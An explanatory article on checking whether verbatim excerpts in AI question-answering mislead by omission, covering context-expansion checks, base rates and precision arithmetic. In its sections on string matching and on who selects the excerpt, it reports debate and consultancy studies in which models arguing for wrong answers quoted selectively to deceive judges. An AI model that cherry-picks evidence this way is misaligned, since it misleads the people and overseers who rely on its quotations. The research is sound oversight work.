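# False alarms and low base rates when checking quoted evidence for misleading omissions

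## What makes a verbatim excerpt misleading, and how is it checked?

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Most current systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which pairs a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text, with a search step that fetches documents for the model to read. Many also show the reader an excerpt, a verbatim passage from a source, as evidence for the answer. A reader can compare an answer with an excerpt in seconds, while reading the whole source might take an hour.

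A verbatim excerpt is misleading when it seems to support an answer that its fuller source does not support. This can happen when the sentences around the excerpt limit or cancel what it seems to establish. Developers can check for this automatically by having a model reread each excerpt with more of the source around it and flagging the excerpt if the verdict on the answer changes. The check can also flag excerpts that aren't misleading, and where misleading excerpts are rare, even a small rate of these false alarms can make most of its flags wrong.

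### How a decomposed system answers a question

Some questions have several parts that no single passage covers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, lists decomposition as a common way to prepare a question for search. The system splits the question into sub-questions and searches for each. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question about Shakespeare's major contributions to literature and his influence on English drama, in which one sub-question covers only the literary contributions.

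*D²Plan* (2026) prompts the model for two to five numbered sub-questions, each of which may use the answers to earlier ones. For each sub-question, the system retrieves documents, selects excerpts and writes a partial answer from them. It then combines the partial answers into a final answer.

Systems differ in how much doubt a partial answer can carry forward. *PCG-RAG* (2026) has the model mark a partial answer as "supported" only when the selected sources establish it completely, and as "provisional" when some identifying condition remains open. *MoG* (2026) requires a bare answer with no commentary, which makes the answers easy to combine. But a qualification missing from the excerpt then can't be added later unless the system goes back to the source, so one badly cut excerpt can determine a partial answer and, through it, the final one.

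### What string matching proves

The easiest check is to confirm that the excerpt appears in the source. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built this check into an experiment on debate between language models. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question about a short story, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. When a debater quoted the story, a program converted the quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation and searched for an exact match. It labelled matching quotations as verified and the rest as unverified. The researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

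Later systems use variants of the rule. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it is one contiguous span of the cited passage, with at least two words and eight characters. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis in the middle, which could easily replace a qualification. Requiring a contiguous span prevents such omissions, but the system still chooses where the excerpt starts and stops, so it can leave out a qualification just before or after it.

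A verbatim match is useful because it proves that the quoted words appear in the source in that order. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and gave GPT-4-Turbo judges only the arguments, accuracy fell, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. But a match gives no information about the surrounding sentences, and a model can exploit that. In a variant of the same experiment called consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Human judges questioning GPT-4-Turbo consultants, in tests that began in December 2023, chose wrongly in 22% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of those errors, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. Such consultants often quoted passages that made their answer plausible and avoided the ones that would have disproved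 it, and to the judge they looked much the same as consultants who were hiding nothing.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues measured a related gap on a different task. They gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions and asked them to back every claim with a verbatim quotation from American Heart Association and American Diabetes Association guidelines. Anthropic's claude-opus-5 attached a verified quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The model that graded support was given only the question, the claim and the quotations. The low figure therefore reflects quotations that contained too little to support their claims, and an excerpt that was misleading because it left out the next sentence would have passed as full support.

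### The limitation that the GopherCite authors named

The weakness has been known for some time. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered each question with a claim and a supporting quotation. The researchers could constrain the model during generation to quote only exact text from the source, which removes the need for a string match afterwards. Human raters found 80% of its answers to a filtered set of factual questions both plausible and supported.

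The team listed "misleading or cherry-picked quotations" among the limitations. Their example was a study that seems convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it. In that example, the missing evidence is in other documents. An excerpt that stops one sentence too early is misleading in the same way, but the missing evidence is in the same document. This case is easier to check because a program that has located the excerpt already has the missing text.

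GopherCite's training could do little against either kind. Menick and colleagues trained it using scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers human raters will prefer. They deliberately gave the reward model the quotation without the full document, so that it would work from the same material as the human users. The raters also judged support from the quotation and the title of its page, so a quotation that misled by omission could earn full marks from both. As a remedy, the team proposed an adversarial agent that searches for quotations against the claim.

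### A misleading excerpt and a sound one

Suppose a system is answering the sub-question "Does the drug lower mortality?" It selects the excerpt "The drug lowered mortality in the first six months" and writes the partial answer "Yes". According to the next sentence of the source, the difference had vanished by year two. The excerpt passes any string match, and a reader who sees it alone will probably accept the answer. Seeing both sentences would lead the reader to reject it, because the source describes a temporary benefit and a plain "yes" claims more than that.

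Now suppose the same excerpt comes from a different trial report, in which the next sentence reads "the effect was somewhat smaller in patients over 70". The system has again left out a real qualification, but the answer is still "yes", so the excerpt is not misleading. Because it resembles a misleading excerpt, it is a hard negative, the kind of case most likely to cause a false alarm. In both reports, a positive finding is followed by a sentence that limits it, so a checker that only looks for limiting sentences will treat the two alike.

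Whether an excerpt misleads also depends on the answer it is used to support. If the sub-question had been "Did the drug lower mortality within six months?", the first excerpt would have been good evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that a logically sound claim can still mislead when readers conclude more than the premises support. In the drug example, the excerpt establishes a benefit over six months, and the reader assumes that it lasted. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines the same problem in news, where a preview of an article can be factually correct but give a false impression because of what it omits.

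Language models make this inference too. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a true statement whose scope didn't match the question. The statement often led the models to a wrong answer on questions they otherwise got right, even when they recognised, if asked separately, that it was out of scope. Adding the correct context nearly removed the effect, which gives some support to rereading an excerpt with more of its source. However, the test was fairly easy, because every statement spelled out its own scope and source texts are often less explicit.

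### Which omissions count

Every excerpt leaves something out, so a checker needs a rule for deciding which omissions matter. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) devised one for a related problem in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. Many fact-checking systems break a long text into short claims and check each separately, which can remove context a claim needs. One of their examples is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker might find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare and call the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. Their second example mentions only "the court" that halted the Florida recount. This looks incomplete, but the omission is harmless because only one court fits the description.

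Since appearances are a poor guide, Metropolitansky and Larson propose treating missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse. To test this, they write a version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence separately for the original and expanded versions, and compare the verdicts.

The same rule applies to excerpts. An omission is material if including the left-out text would change the verdict on the answer. The sentence about year two is a material omission, but the sentence about patients over 70 is not. Metropolitansky and Larson lengthen the claim, while a check on excerpts keeps the claim fixed and lengthens the evidence, so their measurements on claims do not show how well the rule performs on excerpts.

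The rule also depends on how many verdicts are available. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) checks academic citations with four labels, including "partially supported" for a claim whose core appears in the source but which omits important qualifications. In Haan's example, a citation claims that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction in cardiovascular risk, where the source says "up to 50% in some studies". That label is useful to an author revising a paper, but it could cause false alarms in a check that flags every change of verdict, because the harmless sentence about patients over 70 might move an answer from "supported" to "partially supported". Developers have to decide in advance which changes of verdict to flag.

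Comparing verdicts can also miss a correct verdict that rests on the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Evidence about a building architect named John Miller would support this short claim. The full claim would also be judged true, so the two verdicts would match and comparing them would not reveal the mix-up.

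### The context-expansion check

A context-expansion check applies the rule directly. It needs a verifier, meaning a model or person that judges whether a text supports a claim. The steps are as follows.

1. Find the excerpt in its source with a string match. If it does not occur there, reject it.
2. Write the partial answer as a full claim, such as "The drug lowers mortality", and keep the wording fixed from here on.
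3. Give the verifier the claim and the excerpt alone. If the excerpt does not support the claim, it is weak evidence and the check ends.
4. Add source text on both sides of the excerpt: a few sentences, the whole section or the whole document.
5. Give the verifier the same claim with the longer text, under the same instructions.
6. Compare the verdicts. If support has disappeared, flag the excerpt as misleading.

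The third step excludes excerpts that quote too little from a source that does support the claim, a different fault that may be common. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections that claude-opus-5 had read, they found better quotations for many of its claims, and the share with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The verdict on such an excerpt changes from "not supported" to "supported" as more of the source is included, so a checker that flagged changes in either direction would report it as misleading.

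Parts of the procedure exist in other systems. *VeriTrail* (2025) first selects relevant sentences. If they come from an original source text, it gives the model that full text for the verdict, because single sentences may be ambiguous on their own. It does not compare this verdict with one based only on the sentences. *CORRECT* (Zhang and Lee, 2025) also adds surrounding text to evidence sentences, partly to establish the scope of a reported finding. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, an auditing model must confirm that it has checked the context before the system accepts a finding. This is a weaker guarantee than comparing two verdicts, because it relies on the model's own report.

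Anyone checking an excerpt has to decide how much surrounding text to read. In the drug example, one more sentence is enough if it is the one after the excerpt. Metropolitansky and Larson used the five preceding sentences as context in most of their experiments, and that window would miss the reversal at year two. If the two-year result appeared only in a table ten pages later, no small window would include it. Abstracts are no substitute for the full document either, because, as Haan points out, they rarely contain population constraints or acknowledged limitations.

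Adding surrounding text to an excerpt could also change a verifier's verdict for reasons unrelated to what that text says. A similar problem may affect the method in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026), which holds an answer fixed, removes passages from the context and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. Removing a passage also shortens the context and shifts the later text, so part of the measured change may have nothing to do with what the passage contained. A changed verdict is therefore evidence of a material omission, but it can be mistaken.

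### Four outcomes and four rates

Each excerpt that reaches the comparison is either misleading or sound, and the checker either flags it or lets it pass, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts in brackets are invented and assume a batch of 100 excerpts.

| | Excerpt is misleading | Excerpt is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker flags it** | Correct flag (30) | False alarm (6) |
| **Checker lets it pass** | Miss (10) | Correct pass (54) |

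Four rates follow from the table:

- The base rate, π, is the share of all checked excerpts that are misleading. Here it is 40 out of 100, or 40%. Medical papers usually call it prevalence.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of misleading excerpts that the checker flags: 30 out of 40, or 75%. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true-positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of sound excerpts that the checker flags: 6 out of 60, or 10%. Many papers call it the false-positive rate.
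- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct: 30 out of 36, or about 83%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound excerpts that are flagged, here 6 of 60, or 10%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 6 of 36, or about 17%. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one column of the table, while precision uses both. A checker can therefore have the same d and f on two collections but much lower precision on the one with a smaller share of misleading excerpts.

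## Why are most flags wrong when misleading excerpts are rare?

Suppose a context-expansion check catches 80% of misleading excerpts and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If only one excerpt in a hundred is misleading, about six of every seven flags will be wrong, because the sound excerpts it flags will far outnumber the misleading ones it catches. The same arithmetic applies to any checker that searches for something rare.

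### Counting the flags

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 excerpts with a base rate of 1%, 100 are misleading and 9,900 are sound. A checker with a detection rate of 80% flags 80 of the misleading excerpts. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the sound ones. Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, so the precision is 14%. Most flags are wrong because the false-alarm rate, though much smaller than the detection rate, applies to a group 99 times as large.

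If the same checker reviews 10,000 excerpts, half of them misleading, it flags 4,000 of the 5,000 misleading excerpts and 250 of the 5,000 sound ones. Its precision is then 4,000/4,250, or 94%. Precision is higher than before only because there are fewer sound excerpts to flag by mistake and many more misleading ones to find.

The same count works for any batch. Among N excerpts, πN are misleading, and the checker flags a share d of them, which gives πdN correct flags. The other (1 − π)N are sound, and the checker flags a share f of those, which gives (1 − π)fN false alarms. Precision is therefore πdN / (πdN + (1 − π)fN), and N cancels:

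precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining evidence about a case with how common such cases are. It is easier to use in odds, meaning the number of correct flags for each false one:

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × d/f

The first factor, the prior odds, describes the batch, and the second, the likelihood ratio, describes the checker. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16. Multiplying them gives odds of 16 to 99 that a flag is correct, which is again a probability of 14%. In the half-and-half batch, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the odds that a flag is correct are 16 to 1, a probability of 94%.

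A flag with 14% precision is still informative, because it raises the chance that an excerpt is misleading from 1% to 14%. Passing the check lowers that chance to about 0.2%, since only 20 of the 9,425 excerpts that pass are misleading. But a system that treats each flag as a finding and removes the excerpt will mostly remove excerpts that aren't misleading.

The rates in the example are invented, but a real checker on a related task comes close to them. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that check whether bibliographic references are genuine and correctly described. Their own rule-based tool, bibtex-updater 1.2.0, caught 82.0% of the false references in a public test set and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the valid ones. More than half of the references in that set were false, so about 95% of flags would be correct. If only 2% were false, which the team considers realistic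 for papers submitted to a conference, about one flag in four would be correct. The team developed the tool alongside the benchmark and treats its score as an upper bound. Looking up a reference is also a different task from judging an excerpt in context, so the figures show only that a real checker can have rates like those in the example.

### Precision at other base rates

The table gives the precision of a checker with a detection rate of 80%.

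| Base rate (π) | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.5% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 7% | 14% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% | 14% | 45% | 62% | 89% |
| 5% | 30% | 46% | 81% | 89% | 98% |
| 10% | 47% | 64% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50% | 89% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

At a base rate of 50%, precision is high in every column. It is 89% for a checker that wrongly flags a tenth of sound excerpts and 99.9% for one that wrongly flags a thousandth, so both might pass for good checkers. At a base rate of 1%, their precision is 7% and 89%. At 0.1%, most flags from even the better checker are wrong.

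A developer may want to start from the other end, with a target precision P, and work out what false-alarm rate it allows. Rearranging the formula gives:

f ≤ πd(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

In the example, for half the flags to be correct, f can be at most 0.8%, or 80 false alarms among the 9,900 sound excerpts, one for each correct flag. For nine flags in ten to be correct, f can be at most 0.09%, or about nine false alarms. On the half-and-half batch, f could be as high as 8.9% for the same target, which is 99 times as high.

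When misleading excerpts are rare and half of all flags should be correct, the highest allowable false alarm rate is close to π × d, the base rate times the detection rate. The checker must therefore flag a smaller share of sound excerpts than the share of all excerpts that are misleading. With a detection rate of 80%, the limit is 4.2% at a base rate of 5% and 0.08% at a base rate of 0.1%.

### Why a better detection rate helps so little

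In the odds formula, doubling d has the same effect as halving f, but a detection rate of 80% can rise only to 100%, which multiplies the odds by 1.25. In the example, the checker would then find all 100 misleading excerpts but still raise 495 false alarms, and precision would rise from 14% to 17%. Cutting f from 5% to 1% multiplies the odds by five and raises precision to 45%, with no change in the number of misleading excerpts found.

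If a developer makes a checker flag more readily, it will usually catch more misleading excerpts but also flag more sound ones. Both rates rose together in one example from Kim and colleagues' tests on references in May 2026. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 83.7% of the false references and flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. When it could search bibliographic databases, it caught 96.7% and flagged 47.8%. The ratio d/f was about 2.0 both times, so at a base rate of 2%, precision would be about 4% with or without the searches.

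The same tests show that a checker with a high detection rate can be nearly useless. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of the false references but also flagged 70.2% of the valid ones. At a base rate of 2%, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of the false references but flagged just 5.0% of the valid ones, so about 16% of its flags would be correct at the same base rate. That was the best result among the tools the team had not designed.

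Raising the detection rate improves precision more when the rate starts low. Gemini 2.5 Pro and bibtex-updater had almost the same false-alarm rate, but precision was 16% for Gemini and 25% for bibtex-updater, nearly all because bibtex-updater had a higher detection rate. However, at a false-alarm rate of 5% and a base rate of 2%, even perfect detection would give only 29% precision. At that base rate, a developer can exceed 29% only by lowering the false-alarm rate.

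### Why common measures do not show the problem

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be high even when most flags are wrong. In the batch with a 1% base rate, the checker is right about 80 misleading excerpts and 9,405 sound ones, so its accuracy is 94.9%, but its precision is only 14%. In the half-and-half batch, its accuracy is lower, at 87.5%, although its precision is 94%. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that a classifier that never predicts a rare event is 99% accurate when the event has a prevalence of 1%. A checker that never flagged anything would therefore be more accurate on the 1% batch than the one in the example.

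Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their classifier has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. On ten positive and ten negative items, it raises six correct flags and four false ones. On five positives and fifteen negatives, it raises three correct flags and six false ones. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but precision falls from 60% to 33%.

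Counting flags is also a poor way to estimate how common misleading excerpts are. The checker in the example flags 575 of 10,000 excerpts, or 5.75%, when only 1% are misleading. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the size of this error for language models that label rule-breaking content. When such content is rare, the relative error is approximately f/π − (1 − d + f), where f is the false-alarm rate, π is the true prevalence and d is the detection rate, and it comes mostly from false alarms. The example's rates give 4.75, so the estimate is 475% too high.

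The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is another common measure, and its meaning is more disputed. Many checkers score each item and flag those above a threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen misleading excerpt scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The calculation doesn't use the base rate, so the area can be high when precision is low. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measures for image analysis, includes a simulated case with few positives in which the area is 0.95 but average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, is only 0.32.

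In the 10,000-excerpt example, at least half the flags can be correct only if the false-alarm rate f is below 0.8%. That range covers less than a hundredth of the curve's horizontal axis, so most of the area under the curve comes from thresholds at which most flags would be wrong.

Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that ROC plots can deceive readers when positives are rare, and they recommend plotting precision against the detection rate instead. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, disagree that the area under the ROC curve is misleading. They argue that it measures how well a model's scores separate two groups, which is all it was meant to do. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) likewise argues that this area means the same thing at every base rate, and disputes the common claim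 that the area under a precision-recall curve is always better when positives are rare.

The critics of Saito and Rehmsmeier are right about what the area means, but their defence doesn't justify inferring precision from it. Van Calster and colleagues themselves say that no area, however high, shows that a model is useful. To know how many flags will be correct, a developer needs the base rate as well as d and f at the threshold in use.

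### The base-rate fallacy and Axelsson's argument

The underlying mistake is called the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge a case by the evidence about it and neglect how common such cases are. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) proposed that people often predict an outcome by how well it matches their impression of the case, with little or no regard for its prior probability.

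In a well-known example, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, uses the odds formula to calculate the probability that the cab was Green. The prior odds of Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80/20, so the posterior odds are 12 to 17, a probability of 41%. Across three earlier studies with 147 participants, the median answer was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Someone who read an excerpt checker's 80% detection rate as the chance that a flag is correct would be making the same mistake.

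Bar-Hillel thought people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to the case in front of them. In her experiments, they were more likely to use it when they could see it as a cause of the outcome. She also recalls that Meehl and Rosen warned in 1955 that designers and users of psychological tests judged the tests by their hit rates and neglected base rates.

Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, first applied the argument to automated detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), argues that false alarms are the limiting factor for software that detects break-ins to computer systems.

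He imagined a site with a few dozen users whose computers log 1,000,000 audit records of system activity a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would give a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to about 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection.

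Axelsson then compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some others came close, though he doubted that their results would carry over to ordinary use. He called his assumed base rate subjective. It is also 500 times lower than the 1% in the excerpt example, so his requirement is far stricter than what an excerpt checker would need at 1%.

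His advice on how to count false alarms does apply to the excerpt checker. He recommended comparing them with the number of intrusions a detector is likely to find, because comparing them with all the harmless events makes them look negligible. Here, that means comparing the 495 false alarms with the 80 correct flags, whereas the usual false alarm rate compares them with the 9,900 sound excerpts.

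Axelsson also suggested that most operators would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. He based this on research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He found no such experiments on intrusion detection, so this part of his argument relies on an analogy.

### A measured case

The formula follows from the definitions, so it needs no experimental confirmation. An experiment can show how large an error results from ignoring it, and whether d and f stay stable enough between collections for the formula to be useful. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) has data that could answer both questions, though the data came from financial markets and included no text.

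The team's detector searched stock-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow official economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates and could check every detection against official calendars, which list the real announcements.

| Candidate dates | Candidates | Base rate | Detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 0 | 100% |
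| First Friday of each month (jobs reports) | 200 | 82% | 122 | 11 | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month (inflation reports) | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 487 | 18.3% |

The detector's precision on the third set was 0.183, close to the 0.177 the formula gave. Someone who had tested it only on the first two sets might have expected 0.955, the average of its precision on those sets.

Huang and colleagues calculated 0.177 from the third set's own base rate and detection rate, which someone about to run a detector on new data would not usually know. Based on the counts, the detection rate varied from 90% for the Federal Reserve meetings to 68% and 66% for the other two sets. If the team had used the average detection rate of the first two sets instead, the formula would have given about 0.20. This is a little worse than 0.177 but far closer to the truth than 0.955, because most of the error in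 the simple forecast comes from the change in base rate.

The false-alarm rate, f, came from a calculation rather than from the first two sets. Every candidate in the Federal Reserve set was a real event, so the detector could not raise a false alarm there. The set of first Fridays contained only about 36 dates without an announcement. The team notes that a test in which nearly every case is positive gives almost no information about f, the rate that matters most when positives are rare.

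The calculation put f at 36.1%. It was this high because the detector mistakenly compared price moves over two minutes with the normal variation over one second. On the correct scale, its threshold of ten standard deviations was less than one, so about a third of ordinary periods exceeded it. The mistake had no visible effect in the results for the Federal Reserve meetings.

Huang and colleagues then simulated the faulty detector and a corrected one on the same data, with a base rate of 2%. The correction lowered f from 36.1% to 0.27% and raised precision from 5.3% to 88.2%. The formula implies that both versions caught nearly every real event, so almost all the improvement in precision came from fewer false alarms.

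An excerpt checker's false-alarm rate may be less stable than a price detector's. It depends on the share of sound excerpts that are hard negatives, such as the one followed by a harmless remark about patients over 70, and that share can differ between collections. Huang and colleagues could calculate the base rate from official calendars. No such list exists for excerpts, so someone has to estimate π by checking a sample of them against their sources.

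## How common are misleading excerpts in practice?

A checker's precision depends heavily on the base rate. No one seems to have published a count of misleading excerpts, so developers have to estimate the rate from studies of related errors or from how often a checker raises a flag. In medical writing by people, about 8% of quotations seriously misrepresent their sources. In the closest measurement on AI systems, a model classified 4% to 6% of verbatim snippets as missing necessary context.

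### Quotation errors in medical writing

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies in which researchers checked 32,074 quotations against their sources. They estimated that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong and 8.0% contained major errors. The error rate has not improved since such studies began in the 1980s.

In these studies, a quotation is any statement that an author attributes to a cited source, usually in the author's own words. A quotation has a major error if the source does not support it at all. For example, one article claimed that people with Korsakoff's syndrome have an intact immediate memory span, but its sources never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error might be writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes some secondary quotations, in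 which an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper.

The figures give a rough upper limit for the base rate. A statement that relies on a misleading excerpt misrepresents its source, so it counts as a quotation error. But most of these errors may have other causes, such as a misremembered number or a citation to the wrong paper. AI systems also choose and use sources differently from medical authors, so their rate of misleading excerpts could still exceed these figures.

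The rate also varies widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find 5% to 46% of quotations wrong, and 2% to 26% seriously wrong. A developer who took 8% as the base rate for a particular collection could be wrong by a factor of three.

The lower figure of 8.0% may also exclude some of the omissions that matter here. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) reviewed 15 studies and put the error rate at 14.5%, with about two-thirds of the errors major. One of its examples of a minor error is an article that reported no association between serum retinol and later cancer, where the source had found no association with breast cancer. If the question were whether retinol is related to cancer in general, leaving out "breast" would be a material omission. The total error rate is therefore the safer upper bound.

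### Overstated claims and misleading quotations

In an AI-written answer, a claim can go beyond its quotation, or the quotation can give a false impression of its source. Readers can detect an overstated claim by comparing it with the quotation, but they need the source to detect a misleading quotation.

Overstated claims are common. In September 2026 tests of fourteen models on clinical questions, Zhang and colleagues examined 7,049 claims that came with at least one verified quotation. The share of claims fully supported by their quotations ranged from 33.8% for kimi-k3 to 79.0% for gpt-5-mini. In one case, claude-opus-5 advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Claims that added details missing from their quotations, as this one did, made up 87% of the 3,145 cases in which support was incomplete or absent. In another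 115 cases, the claim covered a wider group of patients than the quotation did. Only two claims contradicted their quotations.

None of these figures estimates π, because the grading model was not given the guideline text surrounding the quotations. They do show how much a developer would overestimate the base rate by counting every poorly supported claim as a misleading excerpt.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in deep-research systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The study tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. Of the report sentences that needed a citation, 58.7% had adequate support in reports by Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those by MS-Agent and 7.1% in those by TrajectoryKit.

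Two of the systems also extracted verbatim snippets from web pages, and these snippets did much better. The researchers gave a judge model, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, each snippet and its source document and asked whether the document supported the whole snippet. If it did not, they labelled the snippet as missing context. This label applied to 3.8% of 189 snippets from AI-Q and 6.4% of 110 from MS-Agent, whose search component used GPT-5 nano.

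This is the closest published measurement to the base rate for excerpts from an ordinary retriever, but it is a weak one:

- Each percentage represents only about seven snippets. If the snippets were independent random samples, the margins of error would run from about 2% to 7% for AI-Q and from 3% to 13% for MS-Agent.
- Human annotators checked the method on 50 sentences that AI-Q had written, and agreed with its exact label on 76% of them. They did not check its verdicts on snippets, so its false-alarm rate on snippets is unknown.
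- The test did not include the answer that the snippet would support. A snippet could be a fair extract from its source and still mislead about a particular question. A snippet could also fail because it was impossible to understand on its own, which might not mislead anyone.

Some indirect evidence suggests that most of the snippets were sound. In AI-Q, the component that writes the final report normally works from notes by another model. When Hirsch and colleagues replaced the notes with the snippets, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions.

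### How the unit and the definition change the rate

The error rate depends on whether researchers divide the number of errors by the number of references or by the number of quotations. Many studies of medical quotations used references, although authors often cite a reference more than once. An earlier review by Baethge and Jergas gave an error rate of 25.4%. They recalculated it from the same 28 studies, estimating the number of quotations where a study had reported only references, and the rate fell to 17.0%.

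The base rate for an AI system could be measured per excerpt, per claim or per answer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, claude-opus-5 supplied 1,065 quotations across 222 questions, or about 4.8 per answer. If 1% of excerpts were misleading and the errors were independent, about 4.7% of such answers would contain at least one. If the errors clustered in a few difficult sources, fewer answers would be affected. A developer who used a rate per answer as the rate per excerpt would overestimate π and therefore the checker's precision.

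The base rate also depends on which excerpts reach the comparison. A context-expansion check first discards excerpts that do not seem to support their claims when read alone. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 excerpts are misleading and 380 seem to support their claims. The 380 include all 10 misleading excerpts, because an excerpt must seem to support its claim to count as misleading. The base rate for the comparison is then 10 in 380, or 2.6%, compared with 1% for the original excerpts.

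A stricter definition can have a larger effect than either of these. Claude-opus-5's quotations fully supported 37.8% of the claims they accompanied and at least partially supported 99.7%, so the failure rate is 62% if partial support counts as failure and 0.3% if it doesn't. The developer faces the same choice when added context moves a verdict only from "supported" to "partially supported". If that change counts as misleading, the base rate could be many times higher, and the checker's precision would rise with it. But many of the additional correct flags would concern qualifications that don't overturn the answer.

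### Who selects the excerpt

When a retriever ranks passages by their relevance to a question and returns an excerpt that ends just before a qualification, the cut is usually an accident of where the passage was split. When a person or model is arguing for a fixed answer, leaving out the qualification makes the argument look stronger, so the omission is less likely to be accidental.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) studied this with human experts, most of them university debaters, in a setup like the one Khan and colleagues later used with language models. The experts had read a short story that the judge could not see. In consultancy, where the expert has no opponent, the researchers assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time.

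The study's design largely determines the base rate of misleading excerpts. The story as a whole does not support the wrong answer, so any excerpt that seems to support it is misleading. If experts on both sides found the same number of convincing excerpts, half of them would be misleading. If the experts with the wrong answer found only half as many as the other side, a third would be. These shares are calculated, not measured, because Michael and colleagues counted judges' mistakes and did not classify individual excerpts.

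The judges' mistakes show that selective quoting misled them. Experts arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence from such an expert. This happened even though experts in consultancies quoted more new text per round than experts who faced an opponent.

An expert assigned a wrong answer misleads judges less often when the expert is bad at defending it. The researchers also used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the consultant, and it deceived judges in only 13% of the cases where it argued for the wrong answer. It quoted much less new text than the human experts did and often repeated passages it had already used. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model can use selective quotation more effectively.

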